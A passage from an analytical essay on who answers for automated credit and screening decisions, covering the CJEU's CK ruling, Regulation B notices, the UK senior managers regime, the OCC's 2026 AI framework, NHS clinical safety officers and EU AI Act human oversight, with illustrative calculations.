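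In October 2019, an Austrian court held that this was not enough, and its decision became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the agency had already met its obligations, though the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

CK challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's administrative court. The court noticed that, according to the information the agency had given her, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment the telephone company received had led to the opposite conclusion. Either the agency had explained a different calculation from the one it used, or its explanation had left out a step.

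The court appointed an expert, who proposed that CK receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also proposed that the agency give her a list of scores produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that she must be able to tell which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy the GDPR, the court held, because most people could not understand either. The agency must give this explanation even if the calculation is complicated.

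Because of the word "actually", the agency must explain both how it reached the result that led to CK being refused and why that result differs from the one it gave her.

The Court suggested that an agency might tell an applicant how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the invented case of the stranger's telephone bill, the explanation might read: "Without the unpaid bill of €240, your score would have been above the lender's cut-off." The applicant has never heard of this bill, so she knows at once what to dispute. A formula that gave "arrears" a weight of 0.31 would help her much less.

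An explanation of what would have changed the decision can still mislead. A refused applicant might have passed with €200 more income, a smaller loan, or two more years at the same address, and the agency chooses which of these to mention. She may also learn that the decisive factor was her age, which she can't change. Such an explanation doesn't justify the weight given to a factor.

The Court reasoned that a person who can't understand why software refused her can't make good use of her right to give her view and contest the refusal. It also rejected Austria's general rule against access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something confidential must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see.

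By then, more than five years had passed since the ruling in CK's favour, and the case still had to return to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over €10 a month, so what most applicants receive depends on whether regulators act on their own initiative.

### Two fines over credit cards

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), software had refused several customers' credit card applications although their credit standing was good. When they asked why, the company did not give them adequate information about the logic of the decisions.

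The company accepted the fine, which was considerably lower because it had cooperated and improved its procedures. Thomas Fuchs, the commissioner, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for them in understandable terms.

The Berlin authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 after one customer could not get a clear explanation of why software had rejected their credit card application, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024).

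Both regulators imposed fines for a failure to explain, not for refusing the wrong people. The Hamburg announcement does not state whether any of the customers later received a card. A regulator can fairly easily establish that a letter contains no reasons, but would find it much harder to show that a reviewer had merely glanced at a file.

### The American notice

American law gives refused applicants a right to a reason but not to a human review. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires the adverse action notice. Neither requires a person to make a credit decision or review it afterwards.

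The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, explains the notice in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose it. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

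A lender that refuses an applicant must give the reasons for its own decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, guidance from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. The lender also may not simply pass on the factors that an agency lists as having lowered the score.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary allows a notice to say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also allows "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how her car's age relates to repaying a loan.

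To identify the reasons for a refusal, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 110 | 140 | 30 | 150 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 45 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
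| Income | 70 | 80 | 10 | 105 | 35 |
| Length of employment | 50 | 45 | None | 55 | 5 |

Even when a lender is honest, the reasons it gives depend partly on whom it compares the applicant with. A lender that gives two reasons would list payment history and length of residence under the first method, and payment history and income under the second. The CFPB accepts both methods, but the applicant would respond differently to the two notices. She might be able to prove a second income right away, but she can only wait for her length of residence to grow.

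### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB has cut back its rules and guidance on fair lending, but the duty to give reasons remains. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, these included a 2022 circular stating that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The notice of withdrawal, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not question the content of any of the documents. The withdrawal removed a clear official warning that a complicated model does not excuse vague reasons, but the same duty still appears in Regulation B and its commentary.

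The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises two sets of amendments from 2026. The April rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a protected group even without intending to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for particular groups. The May rule reduced the data that lenders report to the government about small-business loans, including data on the reasons for refusals. Neither summary mentions a change to the notices that applicants receive.

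The April rule took effect on 21 July. Fair-lending groups have challenged it in two federal courts, but the first plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). The parties will file arguments until January 2027. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) describes the second lawsuit as also concerning discrimination, not adverse action notices. As of December 2026, a refused American applicant is therefore still entitled to specific reasons.

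A refused applicant may now be able to do less with the reasons a lender gives her. If her notice lists "length of residence", and recent immigrants do badly on that factor, she can no longer rely on Regulation B's effects test to argue that the lender should stop considering length of residence. She would have to show intentional discrimination, unless the courts restore the old rule.

| | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | US Regulation B |
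|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Solely automated decisions under the contract or consent exception | Any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | Any refusal of consumer credit, whoever or whatever decided |
| Reasons | On request, through the right of access | On request | With the refusal, or on request if the notice offers them |
| Right to give a view | Yes | Yes | No |
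| Human review | On request | On request | None |
| Reviewer's name and rank | Not specified | Not specified | No reviewer |
| Time limit | Normally one month to respond to the request | None for the review | 30 days to announce the decision |

### Whether a reason is enough without a reviewer

Answerability requires a justification as well as an explanation. The notice an American lender sends a refused applicant partly explains the decision to the person with the best claim to an explanation, and the lender breaks the law if the reasons are false. But the lender does not have to justify them. For example, no one has to tell the applicant why length of residence predicts repayment, or listen if she replies that she moved to look after her mother.

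Gardner's distinction between a reason and a mere cause makes the notice look even weaker, because software has no reasons of its own and "length of residence" may describe only what lowered a score. But the lender's staff chose or approved the factors in advance, so the factor is also a ground on which the company decided to refuse people, and the company has put that ground in writing. This makes the company, and only the company, answerable in a limited way.

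A refused applicant would be worse off with only a human review than with only a reason. If the bank tells her only that an employee reviewed the decision and upheld it, she knows that a human was involved but not what she should have argued. European law also entitles her to an explanation, though Article 18(8) does not expressly require the reviewer to give reasons for confirming a refusal.

A reviewer can also uphold a refusal for a different reason from the software's. Suppose software refuses an applicant because of an unpaid bill, and the reviewer confirms the refusal because the applicant's income is low. The reviewer can defend that judgement, but it is a second decision rather than a review of the first. The bill stays on the applicant's record, where the next lender's software will find it. To get it removed, the applicant needs to know why the software refused her.

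Whether the reason or the human review is more useful to a refused applicant depends on what went wrong. If the data are false, the reason matters most, because once she knows it she can have the record corrected and apply to any lender. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in her credit report, though a correction does not oblige the lender to reconsider. If the data are true but give a false picture, she needs a reviewer. Someone who missed payments during a long illness and has since recovered will learn nothing new from a notice that reads "payment history".

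### Six hundred reviews and 30,000 refusals

Suppose a European lender receives 100,000 applications in a year, and its software approves 70,000 and refuses 30,000. If 2% of the refused applicants ask for a review (an assumed figure, to show the scale), a human sees 600 cases, or 0.6% of all applications, and nobody looks at the other 29,400 refusals.

The arrangement appeals to lenders because it takes little staff time. At 20 minutes a case, the 600 reviews take 200 hours, a little over five weeks of one person's time. Reviewing every refusal would take 10,000 hours, or roughly six people working full-time for a year.

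The number of mistakes that human review corrects depends on which refused applicants request it. If 5% of 30,000 refusals are wrong, that makes 1,500 mistakes, and a reviewer who spots every wrong refusal that reaches her can correct only those whose applicants ask for a review.

| Who asks for the 600 reviews | Wrong refusals among them | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly and wrongly refused applicants are equally likely to ask | 30 | 1,470 |
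| Wrongly refused applicants are five times as likely to ask | 125 | 1,375 |
| Only wrongly refused applicants ask | 600 | 900 |

Even in the last row, with a perfect reviewer and no wasted requests, 60% of the mistakes go uncorrected because too few people ask for a review. Clearer refusal letters might lower that share. If the letter gave the reason at once, as an American notice often does, more of the 1,500 would recognise that something was wrong. Under the American rule, all 30,000 would receive either the main reasons or an offer of them, but none would be entitled to a human review.

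The reviews also catch only wrongful refusals. Some of the 70,000 approvals will have gone to people who can't afford the loan, and hardly any of those borrowers will ask the lender to reconsider.

The reviews are also a poor guide to how well the software works. In the middle row of the table, 125 of the 600 reviewed refusals (21%) are wrong. This is about four times the true rate, because applicants with good grounds are more likely to ask for a review. If the lender drew 600 refusals at random and had someone check them as carefully, it would expect to find about 30 mistakes and could estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. This would take the same 200 hours. Article 18(8) does not require such a sample, because it provides for a review when an applicant asks for one.

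## The officers who answer for the system as a whole

An applicant can ask a lender to review her own refusal, but not to change its cut-off score. Someone at the lender chose that score, and it affects everyone who applies. A responsible officer is accountable for choices like this. How much the officer has to answer for, and to whom, varies greatly between countries.

### How a lender lets a model approve loans

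Authority to lend normally starts with a bank's board of directors. The board approves a credit policy, which sets out whom the bank will lend to, on what terms, and how much loss it will tolerate. It then lets a credit committee or a chief risk officer approve loans up to a certain size, and they give smaller limits to individual underwriters. Lenders call these limits delegated authorities. A new underwriter might be able to approve loans of up to €15,000 on her own and have to pass anything larger to a senior colleague.

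A model gets its authority in much the same way, and its limits look like those of a junior employee. An invented lender might use these:

| Application | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Score below 580 | Software refuses |
| Score of 620 or more, up to €15,000, repayments at most 35% of income | Software approves |
| Score of 580 to 619, or repayments above 35% of income, up to €15,000 | An underwriter |
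| Score of 580 or more, €15,001 to €40,000 | A senior underwriter |
| Score of 580 or more, above €40,000 | The credit committee |

An employee who goes against the score records an override. If an applicant with a score of 560, below the cut-off, asks for a review and the reviewer approves her loan, that is a low-side override. Refusing someone with a score of 650, above the cut-off, is a high-side override. Lenders often cap low-side overrides because too many would make the loans riskier than the model predicted. Lenders can also use the records to test the model. If borrowers approved through an override repay as well as everyone else, the cut-off may be too strict, or the underwriters may have useful information that the model doesn't include.

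Most of the power lies in choosing the cut-off score. Suppose a lender earns €600 on a typical loan that the borrower repays and loses €5,000 on one that the borrower doesn't. It breaks even if about 10.7% of borrowers default. Each year 4,000 applicants score between 580 and 589. In the past, 9% of borrowers in this range defaulted, so lending to all 4,000 would bring an expected profit of €384,000. But the chief risk officer fears a recession and thinks 12% will default, which would turn the profit into a loss of €288,000, so she raises the cut-off to 590.

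The lender now refuses 4,000 more people a year, although the officer's own forecast is that 3,520 of them would have repaid. Neither she nor the software has made a mistake. She can justify the cut-off to the board by showing her forecast and calculations. But she can't tell any one of the 4,000 why that person is a bad risk, because she never judged applicants individually.

### What a European bank must assign and document

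In 2020, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, issued guidelines on loan origination and monitoring. They have applied to new loans since June 2021. Under the guidelines, a bank must set out the powers and limits of each person or automated model that makes credit decisions, although it can hold only the people accountable.

The guidelines deal with this partly by requiring the management body (roughly, the board and top executives) to have a sufficient understanding of the technology, its limitations and its effect on lending. The bank must also have procedures to prevent bias, check the quality of the data, compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, and let staff override the model or refer a case to someone more senior.

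The bank must document the model's method, assumptions and data. It must also document how it uses the model's output in decisions and how it monitors the effect of automated decisions on its loans as a whole. The second requirement matters because an accurate score can still do harm if the bank relies on it too heavily. For the invented lender's table, somebody would have to record why software may approve €15,000 but not €25,000.

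Staff with delegated authority need suitable training, expertise and seniority. But the guidelines let the bank decide which officer answers for the model. A bank could satisfy them by making a committee responsible, and its members might then each say that someone else had insisted on the cut-off.

### A named senior manager in the United Kingdom

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms, including consumer lenders, since 2019.

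Under the regime, a firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, such as chief executive or, at a bank, chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what he or she is responsible for managing. Banks must also draw up a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that they can find any gaps before those gaps cause problems.

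The regime has no separate role for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, explained in 2024 that the senior manager who runs a business area is responsible for its use of AI. For a lending model, that could plausibly be the head of retail lending, who uses the model; the chief operations officer, who runs the computers; or the chief risk officer, who checks the model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, tells banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk if they use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Smaller lenders have to use the general rules to work out who is responsible.

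The regulator can hold a senior manager liable for a firm's breach only if it shows that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity involved at the time, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before the regime began.

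Suppose an update makes a lender's software misread freelancers' income, and the lender wrongly refuses 2,000 people over a year. A manager who had insisted on a test before each update, received monthly figures on refusals and acted on the first strange one would probably have a good defence. A manager who hadn't opened the monthly figures, even though they had shown the problem since March, probably wouldn't. Both have to explain themselves, which is close to what Duff calls answering without being liable, except that they answer to a regulator and not to the freelancers.

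The PRA has applied this test to a different kind of system. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its supplier properly. In particular, he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He was not required to write the software or notice each customer's problem himself. The decision is relevant to managers who use lending software from an outside company or buy scores from a credit agency.

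The public can look up approved senior managers on the FCA's register, so an applicant refused credit could find out who runs risk at her bank. But the register doesn't include the managers' statements of responsibilities, so she wouldn't know whether she had the right person. The regime also gives her no right to an answer from that person.

### What Parliament asked for in 2026

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises financial regulators, examined AI in financial services and reported in January 2026. It criticised the regulators and the government for waiting to see what happened, which it thought exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance about AI senior managers need under the regime.

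The FCA had held that its existing rules cover AI. The same month, it opened a review of AI's longer-term effect on retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives.

The Committee's second request addresses a real difficulty with the "reasonable steps" standard. The standard is flexible, which suits a technology that changes quickly, but a manager who can't tell beforehand what will count as reasonable may refuse to use a model that would treat applicants better, or collect paperwork just to protect herself. Some models are also hard for anyone to explain. A manager who can't follow how a model reaches its scores can presumably still test it, limit what it may approve and keep the power to switch it off. Guidance could settle whether those measures are enough, which the FCA's general rules don't do, and few senior managers will want to find out by facing the first enforcement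 action.

### The American guidance on models

The United States has no equivalent of the British regime for bank managers. American bank examiners rely instead on guidance about "model risk", the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or that a bank uses wrongly. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011.

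The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes the 2011 letter, SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC's version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, also rescinds the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on their safety and legal compliance. American examiners now assess credit scoring models under general principles that cover development, testing, validation, monitoring and governance, including clear roles and responsibilities.

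The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models. Many consumer lenders aren't banks, so a letter to bank supervisors doesn't apply to them.

The guidance defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This covers a credit score but excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" with no such theory behind them. The instruction "refuse anyone below 590" looks very much like a rule of this kind. An examiner could still ask about it, because the guidance also covers how a bank uses a model. But a bank might validate its score thoroughly and treat the cut-off as a business setting that needs no validation, even though the cut-off caused the 4,000 refusals in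 the invented example.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". So SR 26-2 doesn't cover software that reads an applicant's payslips, writes to her employer and then approves her loan. The regulators said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about AI agents themselves.

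Even where it applies, the guidance has little force. The OCC's bulletin states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an American bank that ignores the guidance would face criticism only if it also broke some other rule or endangered its finances. In Britain, a manager who ignores her model may be fined personally.

### The framework of November 2026

Seven months later the OCC dealt with the excluded software. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" for what federal law had called artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), no federal bank regulator had issued a framework specifically for AI before.

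In the document itself, the OCC (2026) arranges sixteen components under six pillars. The right-hand column applies them to software that approves loans.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | An example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it approve loans, or only draft a recommendation? |
| Risk | What follows if its output is wrong | How many people could it wrongly refuse in a day? |
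| Control | What prevents wrong or unsafe actions | A limit of €15,000 per loan |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | The head of retail lending |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect a failure and recover | Underwriters who can take over |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | An audit of last year's overrides |

How strict the controls are depends on what could go wrong and how much the software does alone, not on how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

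The OCC applies this idea through four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that in the lowest, Tier 4, a human controls the software and no customer or financial data are exposed. Tier 1 is for software with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts "real-time credit decisioning" in Tier 1 (critical) and AI that assists an underwriter in Tier 2 (high-risk). The tiers have no compulsory scoring formula or fixed set of controls, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

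A bank can therefore move its lending software from Tier 1 to Tier 2 by putting an underwriter between the software and the applicant. This is sensible if the underwriter really decides, but it also rewards a bank for adding someone who only clicks "approve". The OCC seems to have anticipated this problem. Under its framework, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the software does, and a nominal click doesn't necessarily count, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether the oversight worked. For example, a record of 1,000 approvals and no interventions would give an examiner reason to ask whether the reviewer was really deciding.

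The framework is also "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance already covers ordinary models. This leaves an odd gap: a conventional scoring model used to refuse 30,000 people a year, each within seconds, may never be assigned a tier, while a chatbot used to do the same would probably be placed in Tier 1. If consequences matter more than sophistication, both should be in the same tier.

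None of this creates a new duty. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the document to assess themselves. According to Crowell & Moring, departing from the framework isn't by itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", an examiner's notice telling a bank to correct a problem. Existing laws still apply, including the duty to give refused applicants specific reasons. One factor in the tiering is whether the bank can trace an output to a good enough reason for an adverse action notice.

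The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help. According to a footnote, the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", whom the footnote doesn't name. James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin. The OCC therefore divided responsibility much as a bank might, with a named officer who answers for the whole document and an unnamed reviewer who checked the sentences.

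### Whether the framework lets boards off too lightly

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework within three weeks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the OCC ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons.

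The complaint seems too strong about the reasons given for refusals, since the tiering takes account of adverse action notices, but it is more persuasive about discrimination. A bank can give every refused applicant an accurate reason, such as length of residence, and still refuse one group far more often than another. Someone has to look at the refusals together to notice this, and an examiner's checklist would be a natural place to ask who does so.

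A related objection is that the framework doesn't require a bank to name anyone at the top as accountable for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the governance component says that the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, assign responsibilities and receive information on the important uses. Mayer Brown note that such permissive wording runs through the framework.

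The OCC could fairly answer that boards have duties under its other guidelines. Those for large banks call for a formal, written framework for managing risk, approved by the board or its risk committee. The framework should delegate authority to committees and executives and set risk limits for important activities. In the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a bank whose risks differ substantially from its parent company's should have its own framework, so that decisions by the parent's board don't endanger it. These guidelines make a bank's leaders responsible for its lending in general, which must include lending by software. But they were written to keep large banks solvent, and a model that wrongly refuses 2,000 good customers doesn't threaten solvency. Unlike the British regime, they also don't produce a document that states in advance which person manages a given activity.

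Two banking trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers, raised the opposite concern in response to June 2026 proposals from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. They argued that prescriptive expectations for banks, without equivalent ones for nonbank competitors, would discourage banks from adopting AI responsibly and push the activity towards less regulated firms. This concern is serious in consumer lending, because good governance at a bank does not help an applicant whom an online lender refuses. But their argument supports covering online lenders too at least as much as it supports leaving banks alone.

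Better Markets, answering the same consultation in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, broadly accepted the FSB's list of risks, which includes governance and human oversight, and called it comprehensive for the individual institution. The two sides disagree more about whether a regulator should require anyone in particular to prevent problems inside a bank than about what those problems could be.

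### Why some regulators doubt the human in each decision

The OCC's framework distinguishes a "human in the loop," who signs off on each case, from a "human on the loop," who watches the system while it works and can step in.

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

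A good statistical argument supports their view. Suppose the software that misreads freelancers' income raises the refusal rate from 30% to 32% at a lender with 100,000 applications a year. An underwriter who follows the software and handles 400 typical files a month would refuse about 128 people instead of 120. She would see nothing unusual, because chance alone normally moves her monthly total by about nine in either direction. The whole lender would refuse about 167 more people that month, while chance normally changes its total by only about 42. An officer who looks at the lender's monthly total therefore has a good chance of noticing the increase, which no individual underwriter could detect from her own files.

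Some mistakes don't show up in aggregate figures. The stranger's telephone bill wouldn't change the refusal rate, so an officer relying on a monthly report would never learn of it, but an underwriter who opened the file might. She might also catch the fault affecting freelancers on the first day if she compared a payslip with the figure on her screen, though reviewers may not do this reliably. A lender that keeps only the officer therefore accepts that it will miss errors in individual files unless applicants complain.

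The regulators' view calls for some caution because it could also save banks money. One senior manager costs much less than six full-time underwriters, and a bank that wants to dismiss the underwriters will welcome the view that overall accountability matters more. The officer's accountability is worth something only if she has figures that would reveal a fault, time to read them and the power to stop the software even when stopping it loses the bank money. Without these, her approval is as much a formality as that of the underwriter who clicks "approve", but it covers every decision the software makes.

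From the applicant's point of view, the officer answers to the wrong person. The regulator can ask the officer why the cut-off is 590, but an applicant refused with a score of 585 can ask only the lender, and only why she was refused. In the EU, the officer's overall accountability can't replace the applicant's right to a human review, however good the officer is.

### The hospital's clinical safety officer

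English hospitals also need an officer of this kind for their software. The 2018 version of DCB0160, the NHS standard for how health organisations introduce and use IT systems, requires a hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and training in managing clinical risk. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers the companies that make the systems.

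The officer leads the search for ways the system could harm patients. The team records each one in a hazard log, with its likely severity, its probability, and what the hospital will do about it. Before the system goes live, the hospital must argue from this evidence, in a safety case report, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital's top management decides whether to go live. The officer advises them as the clinician who best understands the danger, and an executive accepts the risk on the hospital's behalf.

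Suppose a hospital wants AI to replace the second reader of its mammograms. The log might list the risk that the software's threshold will no longer suit the images after the hospital buys new X-ray machines. Kelly and colleagues met this problem when they ran their software alongside live screening. The hospital might check the software's recall rate every week after any change of equipment, and pause the software if the rate exceeds an agreed limit.

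The director of breast screening answers for the whole service, whether or not it uses AI. A separate clinical safety officer deals with the risks of the IT system, and may do the same for dozens of other systems across the hospital, from prescribing to blood tests. If the software's recall rate drifts upwards, the director should find this through audits, and the safety officer should already have recorded the risk in the hazard log. A trust would do well to write down which of the two can order staff to switch the software off.

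| | Who answers for the system | What has to be written down | To whom that person answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bank | The management body, and whoever it delegates to | The powers and limits of staff and models; each model's method and use | The bank's supervisor |
| UK bank | A senior manager whom the regulator has approved | A statement of responsibilities | The regulators, which can fine the manager |
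| US national bank | An accountable executive, if the bank identifies one | Nothing new under the November framework | The board; OCC examiners supervise the bank |
| NHS hospital in England | The clinical safety officer for the risks of the software; top management for the decision to use it | A hazard log and a safety case report | The hospital; a clinician also answers to a professional regulator |

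The hospital's officer has to be a clinician, so she could in principle understand a disputed mammogram, or at least know which colleague to ask. A bank's chief risk officer must satisfy the regulator that she is fit for the job, but she need not have ever judged a loan application. In Britain, however, the duty of responsibility means the bank's officer can be fined personally if she let the firm break the rules, and DCB0160 has no counterpart to that duty.

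The bigger difference between the two officers is whether other people also review each case. In breast screening, a radiologist or radiographer still looks at every woman's images, so the hospital has that check even if its safety officer is weak. In automated lending, the senior manager has often replaced the people who used to read the files, so if that manager is weak, the bank may have nobody else to check its decisions.

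## Whether the responsible human can catch the machine's errors

If a bank's senior manager is weak, an underwriter who opens each file might still catch a bad decision. Most rules that put a named human beside the software depend on this hope. Legislators rarely set out the argument in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. The machine makes mistakes.
2. A person who looks at the case can notice them.
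3. That person has the power and the time to correct them.
4. So the person reduces the harm that the machine does.

Nobody disputes that the machine makes mistakes. In Copenhagen, the software gave low scores to 14 women in whom radiologists then found cancer. The other steps in the argument are less certain, and it leaves out the risk that a person who can correct the machine's errors may also overrule it when it is right, as the London arbitrators did for 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it.

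### What the EU AI Act expects of the overseer

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, relies on this argument for the systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the work between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, the hospital or bank that uses it.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its human overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

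- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

In Copenhagen, for example, a radiologist would need to know that the software did not compare a mammogram with earlier ones. She would also need to be able to call a woman back despite a low score.

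The duty about automation bias is weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of a bias without resisting it. A provider could try to meet the duty with a warning on the screen or an hour of training, but a radiologist who knows all about automation bias may still give in to it at the end of a long list of scans. The provider can't shorten that list, because her hospital sets its length.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital or bank to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The training presumably has to cover the abilities listed in Article 14, though Article 26 doesn't specify the training's content or length. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per overseer. A lender must tell an applicant that it is using a high-risk system in a decision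 about her, but doesn't have to name the overseer.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, the Act requires two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. This requirement applies only to such systems, so it does not cover mammograms or loans.

The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. This covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this includes the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, and gives diagnostic imaging software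 as an example.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists both new dates.

Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. Under the amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without complying with Article 14 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change, and this may apply to systems in some public hospitals.

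The Commission can also limit certain duties for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include the manufacturer's design duties in Article 14 but not the duties in Article 26, so the hospital would still have to find a competent overseer. Banks meet the Act's duty to monitor a system's operation if they follow the governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign people to oversee it.

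### How many mistakes remain

A simple formula shows how much the overseer achieves:

remaining misses = M × (1 − c)

M is the number of cases the machine misses, and c is the share of them that the human catches. Suppose software rates 20 mammograms as normal although each shows a cancer, and a radiologist reads all 20. The values of c below are hypothetical.

| Who reads the 20 mammograms | c | Cancers caught | Remaining misses |
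|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A radiologist who has seen the AI result | 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| A radiologist who has not seen it | 0.6 | 12 | 8 |

In this example, the same radiologist misses twice as many cancers if she sees the AI result first. To make up for that, the software would have to improve until it missed only 10 cancers, since 10 × 0.8 is also 8.

c depends on which cases a person reviews as well as on the reader's skill. Under Mitchell Katz's plan for New York, radiologists would never open the mammograms that software rates as normal, so c would be zero for those. If a lender reviews refusals only on request, c can't exceed the share of wrongly refused applicants who ask for a review.

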